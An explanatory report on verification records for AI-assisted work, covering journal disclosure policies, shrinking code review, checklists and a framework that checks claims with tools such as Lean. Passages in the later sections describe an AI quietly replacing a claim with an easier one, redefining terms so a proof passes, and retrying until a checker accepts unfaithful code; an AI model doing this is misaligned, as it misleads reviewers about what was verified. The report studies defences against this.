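# Verification provenance records for AI-assisted professional work

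## What a verification record is and why one is wanted

A verification provenance record (verification record for short) lists who checked a piece of work, how they checked it and what they found. It accompanies the work, which may be a legal brief, a financial model, a research paper or a change to a computer program. A useful record covers each claim separately and includes the claims that nobody checked. A claim is a single assertion in the work that could be right or wrong. People have begun to ask for such records because AI systems now draft much professional text, code and analysis, and those who sign the result cannot redo all of it.

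Verification records have no common form yet, even in research publishing, where many journals already have rules on declaring AI use. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) consulted researchers on what a worldwide standard for such declarations should contain. One of their open questions was whether authors should state what the AI did, what humans checked and what nobody could check. They report that verification of AI outputs had ranked as the highest risk at a session of the World Conference on Research Integrity.

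### Use, origin and checking

Discussions of AI at work often confuse disclosure, provenance and verification. Disclosure covers whether the author used AI, and usually which tool and for what. Provenance covers where each part of the work came from. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces the web's standard model for such histories, defines it as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something. Verification covers how anyone checked the work and what the result was.

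In a hypothetical case, a consultant reports to a hospital that patients missed 14% of last year's 50,000 outpatient appointments. The report discloses that an AI model wrote the analysis code and drafted two sections. The consultant's software also kept a full history of the text: the model's version, the data file it read, the time of each draft, and every sentence the consultant changed. The disclosure and the history are accurate, but the hospital's manager cannot tell from them whether or how anyone checked the 14%. The consultant may have read the sentence and thought the number sounded about right, or may have run the code again and got the same result. A colleague may also have counted missed appointments in the booking system without looking at the code.

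The difference matters here because the figure is wrong. The attendance field is blank in 5,000 rows of the file, which at this hospital means the patient never came. The code dropped those rows before counting and found 6,300 missed appointments among the remaining 45,000. With the blank rows included, the true rate is nearly 23%. Running the code again would have repeated the mistake, but counting missed appointments in the booking system would have exposed it.

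Making the history tamper-proof would not have helped. C2PA (2025), the coalition that maintains the Content Credentials standard for signed histories of digital files, says that a credential does not establish whether the provenance data is true. A valid credential shows that the data is well formed, comes from a trusted signer and has not been tampered with. The hospital's 14% could carry one. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, makes a similar point about disclosure: a statement that the author used a model to suggest citations does not explain how the suggestions affected the author's judgment. Mirończuk also doubts that a more detailed form would settle whether authors understand their claims well enough to defend them. Somebody has to ask them, in a thesis defence or in peer review. That seems right, and it means that a verification record can state what people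 did to check a claim but cannot show that they understood it.

In practice, disclosure, provenance and verification records overlap. *ARISMA* (2026), a guideline for systematic reviews (studies that gather and summarise the existing research on a question) that use AI, has reviewers record which data fields the AI filled in, which a human entered and which someone confirmed against the source. It calls all of this provenance, although the confirmation is verification. This is reasonable, since checks are part of a document's history and one document can cover all three. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems, nearly does so. Its disclosure names the AI models that helped and warns that independent human verification is only partial. Software had matched every row of a ledger of numerical claims to the results tables, but human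 sign-off of the rows was still pending. Readers of that paper therefore know what they can rely on. Problems arise when readers take a disclosure, or a long and detailed history, as a sign that somebody checked the work.

### Who needs the record

Financial auditors have long kept records for people who were not there when the work was done. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies, and its standard *AS 1215* sets out what their working papers must contain. The standard's list of likely readers includes next year's audit team, supervisors, a successor firm, inspectors and advisers to a party in an acquisition. Most AI-assisted work has a less formal audience, which usually includes the worker, a supervisor or reviewer, the client or reader, and sometimes a later investigator.

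The worker mostly needs to know what is still unchecked, and it is easy to lose track of this when a model produces forty pages in a few minutes. Workers can also lose track of their own reasoning. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. They asked a few hundred of the survey respondents to compare their current reviews with those from before AI-assisted authoring, and 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. An author who has to write down how they checked a change might notice that they cannot explain it before the reviewer does.

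Reviewers have limited time and need to know where to focus. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed used to decide how closely to review code based on what they knew about its author, such as seniority and the quality of past work. That stops working when they can't tell how closely the author checked the AI's output. One of them now reviews every change as closely as they would an intern's code. A record that separated well-checked claims from unchecked ones would let reviewers start with the unchecked ones, provided they had reason to trust the record.

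The client or reader usually sees only the finished document and has to decide whether to act on it. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of an AI research assistant that draws on World Bank reports, who disagreed about whether to disclose its help. One compared the assistant to a secretary who types a letter, and another thought disclosure was unnecessary once a human reviewer had validated the content. They would not compromise on accuracy. The argument about the human reviewer is fair for people who know what was reviewed, but the client cannot see whether the review took place or what it covered.

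Investigators examine work after something has gone wrong, perhaps years later, when nobody remembers how it was done. The PCAOB requires audit files to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what procedures the team carried out, when, how extensively and with what results, and determine who did the work and who reviewed it. The files must also keep evidence that contradicts the final conclusions. If they leave doubt about whether a procedure took place, an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that it did.

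These needs conflict. An investigator wants everything, and auditors must keep their papers for seven years, but a client wants half a page. The worker has to produce both a full record and a short one, and some people Weaver and colleagues heard from thought even a paragraph describing verification was too burdensome.

### Why the question is pressing now

The pressure on reviewers is clearest in software, because its tools log who reviewed what. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized company that had set out to double its output with AI. Their data covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human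 fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

Most of the remaining reviews were silent approvals, which may follow an hour of careful reading or none. He and colleagues had the company's review logs but still had to use comments as a proxy for the depth of a review, because the logs did not record what the reviewer had looked at. One developer in the study by Newman and colleagues said of authors in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

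*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter at one company. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, about 80% of which they still reviewed. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so the size of the change may not carry over to other places, but the direction probably does.

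Thinner review matters more because AI errors are often hard to notice. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they now encountered subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they encountered it less often. Interviewees described changes that passed their tests but caused harm elsewhere. In one case, an AI fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after the change was in. Errors in prose are no easier to catch. The policy professionals interviewed by Karnatak and colleagues checked citations selectively, mostly when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. This is a sensible way to limit the work of checking, but it misses errors that sound like common sense.

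Mathematics has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts at once in October 2026. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check. Referees cannot read the whole set in a reasonable time, so if the checking is done at all, software will do most of it. Eigner and colleagues point out that a passing check applies only to the artefact, meaning what the tool actually ran on, such as a formal statement or a script. Whether the artefact matches what the author wrote is a separate question, as it was for the hospital's code, which ran without error.

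### Two kinds of checklist

Direct trials of verification records for AI-assisted work are hard to find. The most similar tool with a body of evidence is the checklist. Researchers have studied two kinds, which work quite differently.

A reporting checklist lists the items that a research paper should report. Such checklists exist because authors frequently forget details that readers need, according to *Selecting the appropriate reporting guideline for your article* by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research. The network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes the minimum as enough information for a reader to understand the study, a researcher to repeat it and a doctor to use it in a clinical decision. For a clinical trial, one item is how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Authors complete the checklist while they write the paper, after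 the study is over. The network explains that editors at leading medical journals then check that authors have followed it, and peer reviewers use it to spot missing information.

A safety checklist is a list of steps that a team performs or confirms aloud during the work. The best-known one is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist (WHO, 2009), which has 19 items on a single page. The team stops to go through them before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the last stop, the nurse confirms aloud the name of the procedure and that the instrument, sponge and needle counts are complete, and reads out the specimen labels, including the patient's name. WHO states on the sheet that it is "not intended to be comprehensive" and encourages hospitals to adapt it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives hospitals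 a guide for doing so. AHRQ's *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals* has them confirm that someone will read each item aloud, without relying on memory, so that the whole team can hear.

A tick on a reporting checklist means roughly that the paper includes an item, while a tick on an operating-room checklist means that the team has just done something. If an item is missing from a paper, the author has to add a paragraph. If a sponge is missing, the team stops the operation while there is still time to find it. A verification record could work like either checklist. If the consultant fills it in on the last afternoon, it only reports whether the checks happened. If the consultant has to fill it in as each section is finished, a blank line might prompt someone to open the booking system.

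Both kinds of checklist resemble a verification record in that skilled people complete them under time pressure, about their own work, and other people rely on the result. The people completing them are also tempted to tick the box and move on. But the designers of a checklist know in advance what tends to go wrong. Surgeons sometimes leave sponges behind, so the nurse counts them. An AI error can be in any sentence, number or line of code, and no printed form could have had an item for blank attendance fields at this hospital. Some failures do recur, and Mirończuk lists several by task, among them invented references in literature searches and shifts of meaning in language editing. A fixed list can catch those, but to find the rest, someone first has to work out what the particular document claims. Neither the nurse nor a researcher reporting a trial has to do that to fill in the form.

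### Fuller reporting, more checking, more reliable work

Asking for a verification record might have three effects, and each needs separate evidence. It might lead to fuller reporting, so that the hospital manager learns that the consultant ran the code twice and did nothing else. It might lead to more checking, because a consultant who would be embarrassed to report so little looks at the raw data first. And it might make the work more reliable, meaning that fewer wrong claims reach the client.

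Accurate reporting of checks does not guarantee thorough checking, which in turn does not guarantee a reliable document. An honest record of weak checking is still useful to the manager, who can ask for a recount, but the record alone does not improve the report. Extra checks may go to claims that were already right, or may be unable to find the error, as when someone runs the same code again. A record can also do harm if filling it in takes time away from checking, or if the client sees a neat page of ticks and looks less closely. Researchers also measure the three effects differently. For reporting, they can compare the document with a list of required items. For checking, they have to observe the work or repeat part of it, and for reliability they need to know which claims were wrong.

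The company that He and colleagues studied shows the risk of inferring reliability from the amount of checking. As human review shrank, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Automated review meanwhile grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, which may have made up for the loss. Alternatively, the missing human reviews may never have caught much, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because a count of undone changes misses any defect that nobody has noticed.

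## What AI use disclosures now say about checking

Journal and conference disclosure rules are mostly about AI use. Where they mention checking, they usually direct authors to do it but don't require them to describe it. Some courts also ask for declarations, but those are signed statements backed by penalties.

### What the policies and templates ask for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. In *Use of AI by Authors*, the committee tells authors to review and edit AI-generated content carefully because it can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. It holds humans responsible for the result and warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Authors have to describe how they used AI, but they don't have to explain how they reviewed its output.

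In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) reviewed the policies of 11 large publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. None of the 11 accepts an AI system as an author. When they require disclosure, they commonly ask for the tool's name and version, the parts of the work it was used on, and the nature and purpose of its help. The paper turns these policies into six criteria for a complete disclosure: tool, version, location, purpose, extent, and a statement that the authors are responsible. Authors could meet all six without reporting whether anyone checked the work. The Royal Society's journals reserve the right to ask for prompts and outputs, according to its *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. These would show an editor what the AI produced, but not what the authors did to test it.

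Computer science conferences give even less guidance. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had disclosure policies, and that 29 of those policies borrowed closely from four professional societies. None of the four specifies which details a disclosure should contain. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), offers a sample sentence in which ChatGPT generated "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc."

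Templates and checklists are more detailed, but most of the detail is about how AI was used. The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP) issued its *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing* in May 2025. For AI help with a manuscript, it lists the tool, version, manufacturer, dates of use, a brief description of how and where the authors used it, and a statement of responsibility. The word "verify" appears once, about rights to AI-generated text and images. Yet every item has columns for initials, date and comments, which are much of what a verification record would need.

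The University of Rochester's March 2026 template, *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research*, matches the amount of disclosure to the degree of automation. For low to moderate use, the author completes a sentence naming the tool, the task and how they modified the output. For high use, the university recommends a lab notebook with prompts, outputs, model versions and dates. Human review affects which level applies, so an AI summary of earlier literature counts as moderate use if a person reviews it and high use if no one does. Researchers who review the summary can therefore disclose less, but they don't have to say what the review consisted of. Their description of how they modified the output is a poor substitute, because an author can rewrite a paragraph without checking its facts, and a thorough check may lead to no changes.

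The clearest request for verification is in GAMER, a nine-item reporting guideline for medical research presented in *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (Luo, Tham and colleagues, 2025). Luo and colleagues developed it through two rounds of surveys with 44 experts, followed by online meetings. Under Item 7, authors should describe how they verified AI-generated content and, where necessary, modified it, or explain why they did not verify it. Luo and colleagues argue that readers cannot judge whether the method was appropriate if they learn only that the authors used a tool.

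Their examples are less demanding. In one, the authors checked every citation that the model had generated and replaced those that did not exist or did not match the sentence. In another, they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and took full responsibility. The form has boxes for yes, no and not applicable, plus a page number, so both statements would get the same tick. The expert panel also dropped a proposed item on who was responsible for the AI use, reasoning that all authors are collectively responsible for a paper. A reader with a question about a particular check would therefore not know which author to ask.

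The planned global standard could go further. In their consultation paper of July 2026, Weaver and colleagues propose that authors disclose AI use when it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research or its reporting. The test is whether a peer would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how the authors did the research or assess its reliability. Later human checking would not remove the need to disclose. They also propose 18 categories of research task, from idea generation to editing, for describing what the AI did.

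The draft leaves verification as an open question, but Weaver and colleagues offer sample wordings. The generic one states that the authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content. The "rigorous" one adds that at least two authors reviewed it and that someone verified it independently against primary sources. The descriptive one states that author A re-ran all the analyses and compared the results with the raw data, while author B checked the AI's interpretations against earlier studies. Any author could paste the rigorous wording into any paper. The descriptive wording would have been more useful to the manager with the wrong figure for missed appointments, who could have asked what the comparison with the raw data showed.

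The consultation also asks how desirable it would be to name the person who oversaw each use of AI. Some people think such detail is unnecessary. Jones (2026), in *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*, quotes Adya Misra's view that readers need to know only that authors used AI and take responsibility, and that "the rest seems like a waste of time". According to the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026), a third consultation round will collect comments on a full draft.

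| Policy or template | What authors report | Do they report how they checked? | Do they state responsibility? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE recommendations | How they used AI | No, though they must review the output | The policy makes them responsible |
| Publisher policies reviewed by Ahmetoglu and colleagues | Tool, version, location, purpose, extent | Not a common requirement | Often |
| ISMPP checklist | Tool, version, maker, dates, use and location | No | Yes |
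| University of Rochester template | Tool, task, changes to the output; prompts and outputs for high use | No | No |
| GAMER, by Luo and colleagues | Tool, prompts, role, sections, privacy, influence on results | Yes, but a stock sentence is enough | No separate item |
| Draft standard, by Weaver and colleagues | Substantive uses, by research task | Undecided | Undecided |

### What authors write

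Mohapatra and Pruthi also examined what authors do under such rules. They collected 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the disclosure statements and label their length, the tasks they covered and the details they gave. Its output closely matched human labels on test samples of 100. The search found statements in 12,577 ICLR submissions (64%) and 1,290 accepted EMNLP papers (40%).

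The statements were short and mostly about polishing text. At EMNLP, 91% were one or two sentences long, while 41% of those at ICLR were a few sentences long. Editing the paper's text appeared in 96.5% of ICLR statements and 81.4% of EMNLP ones. Writing or editing code was the next most common use, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Few statements mentioned uses that could directly affect a result, such as generating synthetic data, which appeared in 2.1% and 2.5%. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) found a similar pattern in a manual review of 150 disclosure passages from a much wider range of papers, with only 9% describing the AI as a research instrument or an object of study.

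Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists and found that 71% expected AI use disclosures to include a statement of responsibility, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures had one. The study's closest category to verification is human oversight, which 62% of respondents expected authors to mention. The paper shows how many disclosures mentioned it only in a chart, and the category covers everything from "we reviewed the output" to a description of tests. The researchers did not record which claims authors had checked, by what method or with what result, so we cannot tell from the study how often disclosures contain a usable account of checking.

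Some disclosure statements reveal little about the paper they belong to. One appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In its three paragraphs, the authors say that a language model helped with grammar, phrasing and flow but had no part in the ideas or the analysis, and that they take full responsibility. They also say they made sure the text met ethical guidelines and did not contribute to plagiarism. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authorship as the explanation for the repetition, and a detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

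The 95 copies may all be true, since thousands of researchers use AI to fix grammar and there are few ways to say so. But a copied statement doesn't show whether anyone compared the polished sentences with the originals, and a small change of wording can turn "may reduce" into "reduces". Mohapatra and Pruthi call the statement comprehensive and say it has all the details their respondents expected, but it describes no check on accuracy. Their proposed template would help because it includes an instruction to elaborate after "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work". One of their examples is that two authors tested the generated code.

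*Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, a review from October 2026, reports that AI models from two companies criticized the finished draft in six rounds. Each round checked every factual and numerical claim against the full text of the cited sources, looking for substituted references and for overstated or understated findings. The authors then compared each suggested correction with the literature before accepting, changing or rejecting it. This disclosure gives the method and the coverage (the share of claims checked), which is far more than usual. It omits how many errors the six rounds found and whether the last round still found any.

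*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, a systematic review that followed GAMER, also describes its checking in detail. It reports cross-referencing every piece of AI-generated information with the original articles and data files, and independently verifying all claims. The same section gets GAMER's full name wrong, calling it "Guidelines for Reporting AI-Assisted Materials in Scholarly Work". The error is harmless, but it suggests that readers should not take "all claims" literally.

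### Why disclosure rates range from 0.1% to 64%

Studies of journals have found far fewer disclosures than the conference study. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified 5,114 leading journals by AI policy and found that about 70% had one, which almost always required disclosure. They then searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. Statistical signs of AI text increased about as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

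*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found a higher figure in a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, weighted to represent 1.8 million. One sampled article from 2023 had a statement that its authors had used an AI tool on the text. The share of articles with such a statement rose to 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript, published 79 of the 98 disclosing articles. In 2025, 7.0% of its sampled articles had a statement, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Without Elsevier, the 2025 share falls to 1.3%.

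Timing explains part of the gap between the two journal studies. He and Bu pooled several years in which hardly anyone disclosed AI use, and the disclosure rate in their sample had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. The samples also differed. He and Bu used articles that a script could download, most of them open access, while Cokyasar included subscription articles, including many from Elsevier. Both studies probably missed some disclosures because they counted only statements about help with writing, and He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements.

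The conference papers came from late 2025, when AI use was more common, and from a field that is unusually open about it. The conferences also gave authors an obvious place to disclose. ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, and EMNLP let authors disclose in a submission checklist instead of the main text. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted disclosures of any kind of AI use, whether in the paper or the checklist. Their ICLR figure includes rejected and withdrawn papers.

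Asking authors in the right place seems to affect disclosure a good deal. The best evidence is the contrast between publishers in Cokyasar's sample, although it is not a clean test because publishers also differ in their authors and subjects. A request does not guarantee an answer. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters, reports disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, and describes those figures as likely underestimates of use.

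None of these percentages measures honesty. In early 2025, He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI text for every one that disclosed it. But their method cannot distinguish drafting from grammar correction, which many policies exempt from disclosure, so some authors who disclosed nothing were following the rules.

### Why authors stay silent or vague

Many authors do not realise that their use of AI counts as something to disclose. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI disclosure. One said that it would never cross her mind to declare help with language, then remembered that she had used AI to think up titles. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which participants wrote and generated ideas with and without AI. A week later, participants often misremembered which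 ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had mixed their work with the AI's. An author who writes the disclosure on submission day, months after the first draft, may similarly struggle to recall what they checked.

Authors also expect disclosure to count against them. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 members of the US public rated researchers who delegated part of their work to a language model or to a PhD student. Participants found delegation to the model less morally acceptable. They also trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected the work to be less accurate and of lower quality. Researchers or editors might react differently. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that a statement about translation may also unintentionally reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker.

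The penalty may depend on what readers assume when there is no disclosure. In a later experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), which Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise, readers rated research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of human and AI work. Abstracts written by a human and edited by AI scored highest for clarity, while fully AI-written ones scored lowest for quality and trust. Readers speculated about who had written the abstracts that had no disclosure, and disclosure ended this speculation and increased trust. If readers already suspect AI use, disclosing modest help may therefore be better than disclosing nothing.

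It is still unclear whether evidence of checking would reduce the loss of trust. Niszczota and Conway told participants which task the researcher had delegated but not how anyone verified the output, and Akpinar and colleagues varied how the work was divided between human and AI. A direct test would compare readers' reactions to the same AI use with no account of checking, with a stock sentence about checking, and with a specific account that included errors found and corrected. The specific account might reassure readers, or the errors might alarm them. Mirończuk suspects that people judge the researcher harshly when they hear about the AI before they can see how the researcher evaluated its output. This is plausible and, if true, would give careful authors a reason to describe their checks.

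Many authors who check AI output closely may see less reason to disclose that they used AI. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, respondents rated how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.44 points when the author did most of the work and closely supervised and verified the AI's output. They rose by 0.49 points when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision. The question combined effort with verification, so it cannot isolate the effect of checking. Still, if people act on these views, the most carefully checked uses of AI, and the checks themselves, will be the least likely to be reported.

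A vague disclosure such as "reviewed and edited as needed" can appeal to authors because, unlike a description of a specific check, it gives reviewers nothing to question. One participant in the design sessions preferred to "keep it high level", while others worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much more substantial help. Editors and reviewers said they mostly had to take authors at their word.

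### DAISY, a form for writing disclosures

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research), a web form that takes roughly 5 to 10 minutes, to make disclosure easier. The author rates the level of AI support, from none to high, for six activities: ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and language editing. Open fields cover the tools, the data the author gave them, safeguards, human review and responsibility. The form then turns the answers into an editable statement.

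To test it, the researchers recruited 31 academics, each of whom chose a paper they had worked on. The academics read a short definition of what a disclosure should contain and wrote one unaided, then completed the form and edited the result. The average statement grew from 260 characters to 388. The average score on six criteria taken from publishers' policies rose from 1.9 to 4.4 for the automatic version and 4.2 for the edited one. The share of statements that said where in the paper the authors had used AI rose from 16% to 81% in the automatic version, and the share with a statement of responsibility rose by the same amount. The definition had mentioned both items, so telling people what to include had not been enough.

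The size of the improvement is less certain. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so part of the gain could come from a second try, and the form prompted authors for most of what the researchers scored. Authors were no less comfortable with the fuller statements. Fifteen of the 31 preferred the edited version, nine preferred their own and seven preferred the automatic one. Their comfort is weak evidence of how readers would react.

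DAISY's field for human review makes it more useful for verification than most policies, but none of the six criteria covers checking, so the evaluation did not measure whether the field improved what authors said about checking. One author's published pair of statements gives some indication. Without the form, the author reported using ChatGPT for grammar edits and said that the authors had written and reviewed all the content. With the form, the author disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some of the text and generated or revised several figures or tables. The sentence on checking hardly changed: "All outputs were reviewed and verified by the authors."

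## Recording what was checked

A usable entry in a verification record names one claim, what somebody ran or read to test it, and the result. A blanket statement that the authors verified all AI outputs cannot serve as an entry, because each check tests a particular claim in a particular way.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues base their framework for checking AI-generated research on this distinction between claim, artefact and verdict. At the hospital, the claim was the 14% rate of missed appointments, the artefact was the script with its data file, and the verdict was the script's output. That number was correct for the rows the script counted, but the report gave it as the rate for all appointments.

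Eigner and colleagues see two gaps in every check, one between the claim and the artefact and one between the artefact and the verdict. A reliable tool closes only the second. Lean, for example, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may differ from the theorem in the author's paper. A statistics package likewise gives correct estimates for the data and model it receives, but these may not be the ones the paper describes.

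*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often valid Lean code fails to match the mathematical statement it is meant to express. AI systems translated 227 textbook statements into Lean, without proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 valid translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed 54 as mismatches. One of the textbook statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions without containing the identity.

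Retrying until the tool accepts the code seems to be part of the problem. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of valid translations by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. With this access, the judges accepted 83% of runs that took one or two steps and 12% of runs that took 19 to 24. Hard statements probably need more steps anyway, but the number of attempts would be easy to record.

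Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid code for about 95% of the statements in a single attempt. AI models reviewed the 54 translations that the judge rejected and found translation errors in only 4. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown.

### Freezing the claims and reading the artefacts back

In the framework, a human first states the claims and the conditions for accepting them. Nobody may change either once a tool has run, so the AI cannot quietly replace a claim with an easier one. The AI writes a separate artefact for each tool from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code, because copying would spread a misreading to every tool. It then restates each artefact as a literal sentence and compares that sentence with the claim.

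For the hospital's script, the sentence might be "the code divides the rows marked as missed by the rows where attendance is filled in". A manager who has never programmed could see that this is not the share of all appointments that were missed, and ask how many rows had no attendance filled in.

The definitions need to be frozen along with the wording, because changing a definition can change what the same words claim. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gives an example with Lean's term for the greatest element of a set. The normal definition requires that the number belongs to the set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. If a file redefines the term to require only membership, the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. The consultant could do the same by editing the definition of "missed" in an appendix.

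*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested reading back on 3,234 pairs of a plain-English requirement and a formal version of it. One model described the formal version in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compared the two English texts. The score was the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs caught. The method scored 88% to 93% across four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both sides at once. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of bad pairs caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the requirement biased its description. The person or model doing the read-back should therefore not see the claim first.

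The benefit has limits. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and in Lean the method caught fewer bad pairs than a single model with the same hints. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal version, the strongest judge gained little from the extra step. Reading back can also mislead people. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, reports that a bad translation of "tit for tat" translated back perfectly. It also cites a study of 52 users of machine translation, in which seeing the text translated back raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. In a study with physicians, however, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

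### A worked example

Eigner and colleagues tried the first stage of their framework on two short claims in October 2026. One was that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The function starts at 0, rises to a peak, then falls back towards 0. Its slope, (1 − x)·e^(−x), is zero only at x = 1, so its peak value is 1/e, or about 0.36788.

The claim that the maximum is 0.37 is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100 and true if it is rounded. The framework does not let the AI guess when the reading could change the answer. The system therefore treated the two readings as separate claims, one that the maximum is exactly 37/100 and one that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375. The other claim was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Three tools checked all three claims.

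| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with a partial read-back | Proved |

Wolfram Language found the maximum, 1/e, and confirmed that the function never exceeds it. MATLAB found the same peak but could not prove that the function stays below it everywhere else, so both readings remained inconclusive in MATLAB.

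The Lean proof starts from the fact that t + 1 ≤ e^t for every number t. Setting t = x − 1 gives x ≤ e^(x−1), and multiplying both sides by e^(−x) gives x·e^(−x) ≤ 1/e. Since e is greater than 2.718, 1/e is less than 0.37. The function therefore never reaches 0.37, which refutes the exact reading. For the rounded reading, Lean also checked that 1/e lies between 0.365 and 0.375.

The read-back revealed a weakness in the MATLAB proof that 6 divides n³ − n. MATLAB had checked six cases, one for each possible remainder when n is divided by 6. The argument that these cases cover every n appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB does not check.

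The author still has to say which reading of 0.37 they meant. If they meant the exact value, the paper should print 1/e instead.

Eigner and colleagues ran only this first stage and have not evaluated the framework. They have not measured how often it finds mismatches, how much time it takes or saves, or what a careful reader would find without it. The same AI wrote the artefacts for all three tools and read them back, so it could have made the same mistake three times.

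### Verdict labels and human decisions

The second stage is an audit. The auditor, which can be an AI, compares the artefacts with the frozen claims without seeing the artefact builder's reasoning. It also changes one condition or data item at a time and reruns the check. At the hospital, deleting the 5,000 blank rows would have left the answer at 14%, a sign that the script had never used them.

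Each claim then gets one of five labels. If several apply, it gets the worst one. The table lists the labels from worst to best, with hypothetical versions of the hospital's check as examples.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement changed | The artefact answers a different question | The script covers only the 45,000 rows with attendance filled in |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the artefact matches the claim | The report does not say whether a same-day cancellation counts as missed |
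| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The script uses the right definition, but one clinic's data is missing |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The rate is right, but the script works it out from billing records instead of attendance |
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The script covers all 50,000 appointments and counts blanks as missed |

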